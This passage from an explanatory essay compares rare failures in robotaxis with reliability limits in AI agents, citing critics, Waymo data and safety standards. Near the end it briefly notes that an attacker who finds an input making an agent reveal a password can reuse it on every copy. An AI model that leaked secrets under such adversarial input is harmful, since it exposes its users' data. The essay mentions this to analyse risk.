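| Poutine | Vision-language model | 2025 | 7.99 |
| NativeDrive-C | Multimodal foundation model | 2026 | 7.86 |
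| VMA | Sun and colleagues' own planner | 2026 | 8.06 |

The best vision-language model did well, but another barely beat the small image network. General knowledge does not guarantee better driving, and how a model is trained matters a great deal. Poutine, for example, improved with further training that rewarded it directly for high scores. Xu and colleagues also found that extra data from other sources helped the vision-language models more than the diffusion models. They suspect that reasoning in words helps a model transfer what it has learned between datasets, but they did not test this separately.

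A path can score well and still be unsafe. Sun and colleagues checked whether models' paths in 151 of Waymo's scenes added a threat that the expert driver's path had avoided. Of the paths from their own version of Poutine, 65 per cent did, compared with 51 per cent of those from RAP, another leading planner. Poutine created more threats even though its average distance error was smaller. Even among the paths with the highest ratings, about 40 per cent added a threat.

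These percentages are not crash rates. Sun and colleagues left out scenes where the expert kept going at a steady speed, and they told reviewers to include possible future dangers. Their list of 32 threats also covers poor-quality driving, which was the most common problem. Threats involving a collision appeared in 17 per cent of Poutine's paths and 9 per cent of RAP's. The results show that models can score well on a test of unusual scenes while making many dangerous choices in them. But Poutine and RAP are research models, so the results don't show how often Waymo's robotaxis would fail in the same scenes.

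The two planners also tended to fail in the same scenes, although their designs differ. The sets of scenes in which they added threats overlapped by 73 per cent. If this also holds for commercial systems, different companies' cars may have trouble with many of the same situations.

### Simulated rare scenes

Engineers can also create rare situations in a simulator. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that random simulation is inefficient because it may spend almost all its time on safe cases. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) instead used importance sampling, which generates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then corrects for it. If a condition comes up 1,000 times too often in the simulator, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.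 Engineers can then estimate a very low crash rate from far fewer runs, but the estimate covers only the conditions they have included. As Koopman objected in 2018, simulation tests only what engineers have thought of.

World models may partly overcome that objection. These networks learn from video how scenes look and change, so they can generate events that no engineer has described in code. Some researchers also use them to drive. *DriveWAM* (2026) turned a general video model into a driving model, which improved as its training data grew from 4,000 to 100,000 clips. *4D-WAM* (2026) presents another driving model, which planned plausible paths through Waymo recordings, including dark night scenes, without having trained on any Waymo data. However, the paper supports this result only with selected examples and doesn't report a failure rate.

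*OpenLongTail* (2026) tested generated scenes more directly, by converting ordinary single-camera videos into the several matching camera views that a driving model needs. Models trained on these scenes coped better with rare events in closed-loop simulation and handled some cases they had previously failed. But the benefit depended on how closely the original videos matched the rare events in the test, and adding more video was not enough. Engineers still needed footage of something similar and had to know roughly which situations they were preparing for.

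## Do rare failures cap autonomy or only delay it, in cars and in other AI systems?

If engineers need to know roughly which situations they are preparing for, some situations will always surprise them. The ceiling view builds an argument on this:

1. An open environment, such as a public road, keeps producing situations that nobody has prepared for.
2. A system that learns from examples fails unpredictably in some of them.
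3. Where a failure can kill, people will tolerate very few.
4. Unsupervised autonomy therefore stays below an acceptable standard, however much data and time companies add.

All three premises can be true and the conclusion still false, because none of them includes a failure rate. Suppose a car meets something new every 100,000 miles, responds dangerously to one in ten of these surprises, and injures someone in one in ten of those cases. The car keeps meeting surprises and never learns to handle them all. Yet they cause one injury crash every 10 million miles, compared with about 38 for average human drivers over the same distance on the streets where Waymo operates. The car's numbers are invented, but they show why a sceptic has to establish that the failure rate will stay above the rate people accept.

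### What four critics claim

In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that edge cases were still the problem with driverless cars. He said more complicated settings tend to produce more unanticipated outliers, and he wanted researchers to look for new ways to cope with them.

Philip Koopman adds that ordinary things can combine in a practically infinite number of ways. He once saw a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. The gap between them looked clear, but something seemed odd, so he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see, and if he had driven through the gap he would have dragged the dog down the road. Koopman thinks companies need to catch only enough of these cases for people to live with the remaining risk, but he doesn't expect them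 to do so in the foreseeable future.

Missy Cummings, who now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, takes the strongest position. She told the podcast The Deep View that driverless cars have difficulty forming a correct picture of the world and that companies are "never going to solve it". The reason she gives in IEEE Spectrum's *What self-driving cars tell us about AI risks* is that the AI in cars works on the same principles as ChatGPT, using statistics to guess the next steering input as a chatbot guesses the next word.

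In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) objects mainly to the word "driverless". He thinks cars that call on remote humans fall somewhat short of Level 4. But he thinks Waymo has a chance of succeeding, and that the rate of human intervention will decide whether it does, because that rate determines whether the business can make a profit.

Of the four, only Cummings clearly claims that the limit on autonomy is permanent. Koopman's position is closer to a very long delay, with human backup in the meantime. Brooks holds a version of the bounded view and adds a commercial test.

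### Do surprises and unpredictable failures add up to a ceiling?

Surprises will probably continue. In November 2025, Brooks was taking delivery of a nine-foot load on a steep San Francisco street. The load stuck out past the side of the truck, and an empty Waymo coming down the hill tried to squeeze by. Brooks walked towards it until it backed up, then blocked two more attempts. Eventually it turned round and left, and he inferred that a remote human had told it where to go. He believes the car had not detected the delivery driver and could have injured him.

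Trucks, pallets and delivery drivers are all common, so the story supports Koopman's point about combinations. The car did not interpret the scene correctly, but it reliably gave way to a person standing in front of it. A simple, general response like this can prevent harm in many situations that the software misinterprets.

Waymo's most persistent failures are weaker evidence that new situations never run out. Bob Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash*, uses the freeway construction recall to predict that AI will plateau in the real world. He also complains that highway construction is hardly rare. If he is right, Waymo had plenty of closures to learn from, and its trouble with them came from the difficulty of the task or from poor engineering. Either could cause a plateau without an endless supply of new situations.

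The premise about unpredictable failure combines two problems, randomness and sensitivity to small changes. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings says that neural networks are nondeterministic by design and that a chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time. But a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. Chatbots vary mainly because their developers have the software choose words partly at random, which the developers of a driving system need not do. The more serious problem is that, even without randomness, a small change in the scene can lead to a very different response, and engineers can't tell in advance which changes will do so.

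Developers reply that they can search for such changes before the cars encounter them. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes how the company turns a recorded scene into a simulated one. Engineers use text prompts to change the weather or the time of day, and a model generates matching camera and lidar data. Another system, the Critic, looks for subtle edge cases in the software's driving, and Waymo uses the results for further training. Other companies are training models to reason through rare cases instead of writing a rule for each one. The Conversation gives the example of Alpamayo, the chipmaker Nvidia's family of driving models.

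Koopman expects generated training data to help but not to be enough. Waymo's experience is consistent with that. It published its description in December 2025, and four months later its cars began driving past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many other failures the Critic prevented.

The history of aviation automation shows that an early run of strange failures need not be permanent. During the three years Cummings flew F-18 fighters for the US Navy, one person died every month on average, and she attributes all of these deaths to problems between pilots and the aircraft's computers. Worldwide, aircraft accidents rose for a time in the 1980s and 1990s and then fell again. Cummings concludes that designers should plan automation around people. But airlines kept their pilots, and Marcus, who wrote his essay aboard a Boeing 747 whose autopilot flew for much of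 the nine-hour trip, said he would not trust the plane without its human crew.

### Does remote help concede the argument?

Koopman thinks the industry has admitted defeat on edge cases by hiring remote assistants. He argues that robotaxis are not currently viable without them, except within very tight operating limits. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, takes a similar view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that companies had moved the person out of passengers' sight rather than removing them. Karpathy added that he did not know the details of Waymo's system.

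Waymo has only one remote agent on duty for every few dozen cars, so the comparison with a hidden driver goes too far. Brooks reports a belief that cars need advice every few miles, but the companies have not published the figure. Koopman's more useful point is that remote help makes a car safer only if four things go right:

- The car must recognise that it needs help.
- The assistant must understand the scene, including anything important that happened before the request.
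- The assistant must have enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem.
- The assistant must not make a mistake that the car cannot detect.

Each of these has gone wrong at least once. Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes, apparently without recognising a problem. Cruise's remote workers connected too late to prevent a car from dragging a pedestrian, and described the incident as a minor collision. A remote assistant in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus was not active.

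Koopman stretches the scheme too far when he says that every driverless incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. When a child ran out in front of a Waymo in Santa Monica, no remote assistant could have helped in time, and Koopman's criticism was that the car had approached too fast. Some rare situations develop in a second or two, so the car has to handle them alone. Remote help can therefore make up for the car's weaknesses in slow, confusing situations but not in sudden ones, where the published crash figures suggest that Waymo's cars already do better than most people.

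### Which forecasts have failed

Optimists have the worse record at predicting dates. Brooks keeps a list of twenty forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the start of 2026, and by his reckoning none had come true, even late. Around 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo took Karpathy on a drive through Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect, and he thought at the time that the product was very close.

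Several sceptics have been wrong about whether the technology would work at all. Cummings argued years ago in Marketplace's *Self-driving cars might never be able to drive themselves* that the deep learning in cars does not actually learn. In January 2024, a few months after Cruise lost its permits, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated". Waymo was still driving in San Francisco then, and its fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars.

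Brooks has been more careful than most, but his forecasts have a mixed record. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, though he does not fully count it because humans still help the cars and riders have less choice of where to stop than with a human driver. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years away from realistically deploying a robotaxi without a steering wheel, but the Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin eight months later.

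His forecast about the speed of expansion still stands. He said such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in late November 2026 Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo did beat his expectations for the year, since he had noted its promise to reach ten cities. Generally, the most accurate forecasts have been about how widely and cheaply the cars would spread, and their accuracy has several explanations besides rare failures. The forecasts that the cars could not manage without a driver have held up poorly, unless "without a driver" also rules out advice by video link.

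### How safe is safe enough?

Whether rare failures cap autonomy depends on how many failures, and which ones, people will accept. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a car should have to meet several standards at once. Three of these standards lead to very different assessments of Waymo's record.

One possible standard is that driverless cars should be safer overall than the average human driver. A German ethics commission adopted a version of this in 2017, asking for "a positive balance of risks" compared with human driving. People disagree about how much safer the cars should be. A RAND report popularised the idea that companies should deploy cars that are just 10 per cent safer. A study by Liu and colleagues, cited by Koopman and Widen, found that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as a human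 driver, but that broad acceptance would require cars a hundred times as safe.

On city streets, Waymo's cars have about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark (3.77 ÷ 0.67) and nearly 20 times fewer serious ones. They pass RAND's test and the bare tolerance test but fail the hundredfold one. If the cars stay at this level, people who insist on the hundredfold test would see a limit on autonomy, but people who accept the tolerance test would not.

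A company can also improve its ratio by choosing safer roads. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, a difference as large as the safety margin people say they would need to tolerate driverless cars. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for location, which removes much of this problem.

Koopman and Widen warn of another distortion, which they call a risk subsidy. A driverless car may look safer than the average vehicle only because it has automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack, even though its software drives less safely than a person would in the same car. This probably isn't true of Waymo, because its cars also had far fewer insurance claims than recent human-driven models in the Swiss Re study.

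One standard requires a driverless car to be no worse than a human driver in any one kind of situation. It reflects Koopman and Widen's objection to shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, even when total harm falls. In their most extreme example, every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

Waymo's cars meet this standard for all eight main types of injury crash the company reports, including those with pedestrians and cyclists. For narrower situations, such as school buses and construction zones, outsiders don't know how many the cars have encountered and have no comparable rate for human drivers.

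The narrower the situation, the longer it takes to check. Suppose one situation accounts for 1 per cent of the serious injury crashes that human drivers have, or 0.0021 per million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no worse there, a company would have to drive this far without a single such crash:

2.996 ÷ 0.0021 ≈ 1,430 million miles

That is about six years of driving at the pace of Waymo's fleet in September 2026. If people divide driving finely enough, no fleet could pass, and chance alone would make an excellent fleet look worse than humans at something. The standard works only for a limited list of situations that people agree matter most.

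One standard is that a driverless car should make **no mistake that a competent human driver would avoid**. Koopman and Widen want computer drivers to answer for negligence as people do, because courts judge the particular case and not the driver's average. They write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". By this standard, Cruise failed when its car drove on with a woman underneath it, and Waymo has failed repeatedly around school buses and closed lanes.

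Taken literally, this standard caps autonomy, because one such failure anywhere in a large fleet violates it. Human drivers as a group could not meet it either, since five ordinary vehicles passed a school bus in Austin alongside a Waymo. Koopman and Widen themselves ask for "vanishingly small amounts" of negligent driving. A company could eventually achieve that, and regulators could measure it if they had counts of encounters.

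| Standard | Waymo on city streets | Waymo on freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average human overall | Met for injuries, unsettled for deaths | Unknown, since the benchmark leaves out freeways |
| No worse in any one kind of situation | Met for the main types of crash, unknown for school buses | Unknown, and doubtful around roadworks |
| Almost no failures that a competent human would not make | Not met | Not met |

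The public argument often mixes these standards. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" in the *New York Times*. The surgeon compared them to a medical trial stopped early because the treatment works so well that giving patients a placebo would be unethical. More than 39,000 Americans had died in vehicle crashes the previous year. Schneier thought the article read as if Waymo had paid for it.

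The comparison with a trial is a good argument under the average standard, but when doctors stop a trial early because the treatment works, they have learned only that it works for patients like those in the trial. Waymo's results come from mapped city streets with little or no snow, and many of the 39,000 deaths happened on rural roads and freeways. The results therefore strongly support putting more driverless cars in Phoenix, but sending them everywhere would rely mostly on predictions of how they would perform in other conditions.

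David Zipper (2026) says in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't yet know whether they are. That is still true for deaths, but after 271 million miles of driving it is hard to defend for injuries.

Regulators in the United States and the European Union ask whether a risk is unreasonable, while British regulators ask whether it is as low as reasonably practicable. Under the British test, a company has to fix a known fault if the fix is cheap, however safe its cars are on average. A car twenty times safer than a human driver could therefore fail the test if it had such a fault.

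### Each further nine

Several writers treat driverless cars as a preview of other AI systems, especially agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In the best-known version of this comparison, Karpathy told Patel that progress is a "march of nines", in which going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability takes about as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. A demonstration needs only the first nine, or 90 per cent. He thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in about five years.

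If each nine takes T years, the failure rate after t years is:

failure rate = 10^(−t/T)

This curve falls without leveling off, so the march of nines suggests that rare failures delay autonomy rather than cap it. The length of the delay depends on how fast the fleet's total mileage grows. When surprises have a moderately heavy tail, a fleet needs about 100 times the miles to cut first encounters to a tenth. A fleet that triples its total mileage every year makes each such cut in about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3). Once the fleet stops growing, each tenfold cut takes far longer than the one before, unless the software gets better at learning from each mile.

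Long tasks make the missing nines more important. If an agent has to complete 1,000 steps in a row, and each step independently succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets through all of them is:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task, but neither is usually true. An agent that writes software can run the program, notice that it fails and try again. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective reliability at each step rises from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, and its chance of completing the task rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

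Driving works this way too. Waymo's cars have one injury crash about every 1.5 million miles, or about 360 million seconds of driving at an average of 15 mph. The software makes several decisions each second. No network is that reliable at every step, so most of its errors must be harmless or corrected by the next decision. The dangerous errors are those the system keeps repeating because it has misunderstood the scene, as Cruise's system did when it recorded a collision on the wrong side of the car.

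### What the comparison predicted, and what happened in 2026

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop, where better software produces better data, which in turn improves the software. AlphaZero went through this loop in hours, while cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a "capability-reliability gap" and expect it to slow the use of AI wherever errors have serious consequences.

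They give a medical example in which the gap appeared after release. A tool from the software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis accurately, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tool was in effect using doctors' diagnoses to predict sepsis. Like a driverless car with a good record in Phoenix, it had done well on tests that left out what made the real task hard.

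Agents then improved faster than the comparison with cars would suggest. In October 2025, Karpathy said of them, "They just don't work." By December he had gone from writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand to leaving 80 per cent of it to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called agents reliable in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (February 2026). A month later he said on a podcast that he had hardly typed a line of code since December (Fortune, 2026).

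His change of mind is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of slow progress, including his own. It doesn't refute the march of nines, though, because he still advised people to watch agents "like a hawk" on code that matters. In driving terms, his agents were at Level 2, doing most of the work while an expert supervised. A system can be extremely useful at that level long before anyone should leave it unsupervised.

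Other evidence from 2026 concerns agents working with much less supervision. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the announcement with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not said how often people restarted or fixed anything. They still accepted the project as part of mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Their complaint about the missing information closely resembles the one about robotaxi companies, which also do not disclose how often people intervene.

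*AI is Not Normal Technology* challenges the comparison on different grounds. It accepts the gap between capability and reliability and the slow spread of AI in dangerous fields, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. The objection has some force, because a technology can change a profession while people still check its work, as AI already has in programming. But robotaxis had to drive without a person before they could change much about taxis.

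### Which conditions carry over

Cars and other AI systems differ in ways that point in both directions.

| Condition | Driverless cars | Other AI systems | Compared with cars, trust without supervision is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe stop | Usually possible, but may block a road | Free for most office tasks, impossible for some live systems | Easier in most cases |
| A domain that operators can fence | A map boundary, which keeps out snow but not road crews | Permissions and isolated test systems, but open-ended requests | Easier for narrow tools, harder for general assistants |
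| Compulsory incident reports | Federal crash reports since 2021 | Seldom as complete | Harder to check |
| Physical cost of trials | High | Low for software, high where people or machines are involved | Quicker to develop |
| Reversible errors | Injuries are permanent | Edits are reversible, leaks and payments often are not | Easier only for reversible work |
| Adversaries | Occasional pranks and sabotage | Attackers who search for weaknesses | Harder |
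| General knowledge | Limited by the need to react at once | Large models with time to think | Easier |

A coding agent that can't handle a situation can wait without blocking anyone, but a stopped car may delay an ambulance. Some other systems, such as programs that control chemical plants or power grids, have no safe way to stop, and they may have less time than a car does to get human help.

Brooks thinks limits will matter more than further training for large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most agents. He argues that "boxing things in" makes them usable, and he expects companies to compete over the mechanisms for doing it. This is the bounded view applied to software. An operator can give an agent access to only one folder, or require approval before it spends money, and such limits are easier to enforce than a rule about driving in heavy rain. But a general assistant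 is valuable because people can ask it for anything, and each restriction removes some of that value. Its users also decide what situations it encounters, whereas Waymo chooses the cities where its cars drive.

There is less public evidence about AI failures outside driving. Much of what outsiders know about Waymo's failures comes from federally required reports, bus cameras, police officers and passengers with phones. If an AI agent makes a subtle mistake in a company's accounts, nobody may notice, and if someone does, the company has little reason to publish it. A long period without known failures is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for an office agent than for a robotaxi.

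Patel objected that companies can deploy AI models widely at much lower cost than robotaxis, because each additional robotaxi requires building a car, while another copy of a model costs very little. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than the physical world. Developers can also run an agent through a million practice tasks overnight without its mistakes hurting anyone, so it can go through the learning loop more like AlphaZero than like a car. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an agent needs to know is unwritten knowledge inside particular organisations, which it can learn only by working there.

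Copies of the same software also share its faults, and Koopman and Widen warn that this can undermine any forecast that assumes independent failures. Thousands of Waymos share their software, but a fault in a language model could reach more people at once, because millions may use the same model on the same day.

Karpathy told Patel that failures in production software can be as serious as failures on the road. A single security hole can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible damage "almost unbounded". This weakens the common argument that driverless cars took so long because failures on the road do so much harm, and that software should therefore be easier. Patel cited a common estimate that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. He said a coding agent would reach the equivalent of seven years much sooner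 because it writes code constantly. Software is therefore easier only when someone can catch errors before they do harm, and it loses that advantage when an agent can publish, pay or delete without review.

Adversaries are probably the largest difference between driving and other uses of AI. People have immobilised robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the hood, and Karpathy expects similar attacks on other AI systems. But most people on the road want to avoid a crash. The method of counting rare events depends on this, because it assumes that a one-in-a-billion situation comes up once in a billion times. An attacker who finds an input that makes an agent reveal a password can send it to every copy of that agent the same afternoon, so a low average failure rate gives no protection.

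Attackers also need far less reliability than defenders do. If an AI-assisted attack works 1 per cent of the time and each attempt costs almost nothing, an attacker can make 300 independent attempts and have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but they note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt it.

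The best reason to expect other AI systems to avoid the cars' long delay is that large models already have general knowledge. Patel pointed out that much of the decade was spent on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down another road, and that large models now come with much of this. Agents can also take minutes over a hard decision, while a car must respond within a fraction of a second, which limits the size of the model it can run. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of the needed knowledge large models provide without extra work, and said they still had many gaps. His doubt has some support from a driving model built on a large vision-language model, which scored barely higher than a small image network on Waymo's unusual scenes.

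In 2023, Marcus predicted that the troubles of driverless cars would recur in automated doctors and psychiatrists, all-purpose assistants and home robots. These systems differ too much for one forecast to cover them all. A home robot shares most of a car's difficulties, including the need for physical testing and the risk of permanent injury, but it can usually stop without blocking anyone. An assistant that drafts letters for a person to approve has hardly any of these difficulties.

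Cummings objects most strongly to putting large language models in control of weapons, and almost as strongly to putting them in control of nuclear reactors. Under the conditions in the table, weapons are the clearest case against unsupervised autonomy. An enemy will deliberately create situations that the developers never tested, realistic trials are scarce, nobody can reverse a mistaken strike, and the armed forces may keep failures secret.
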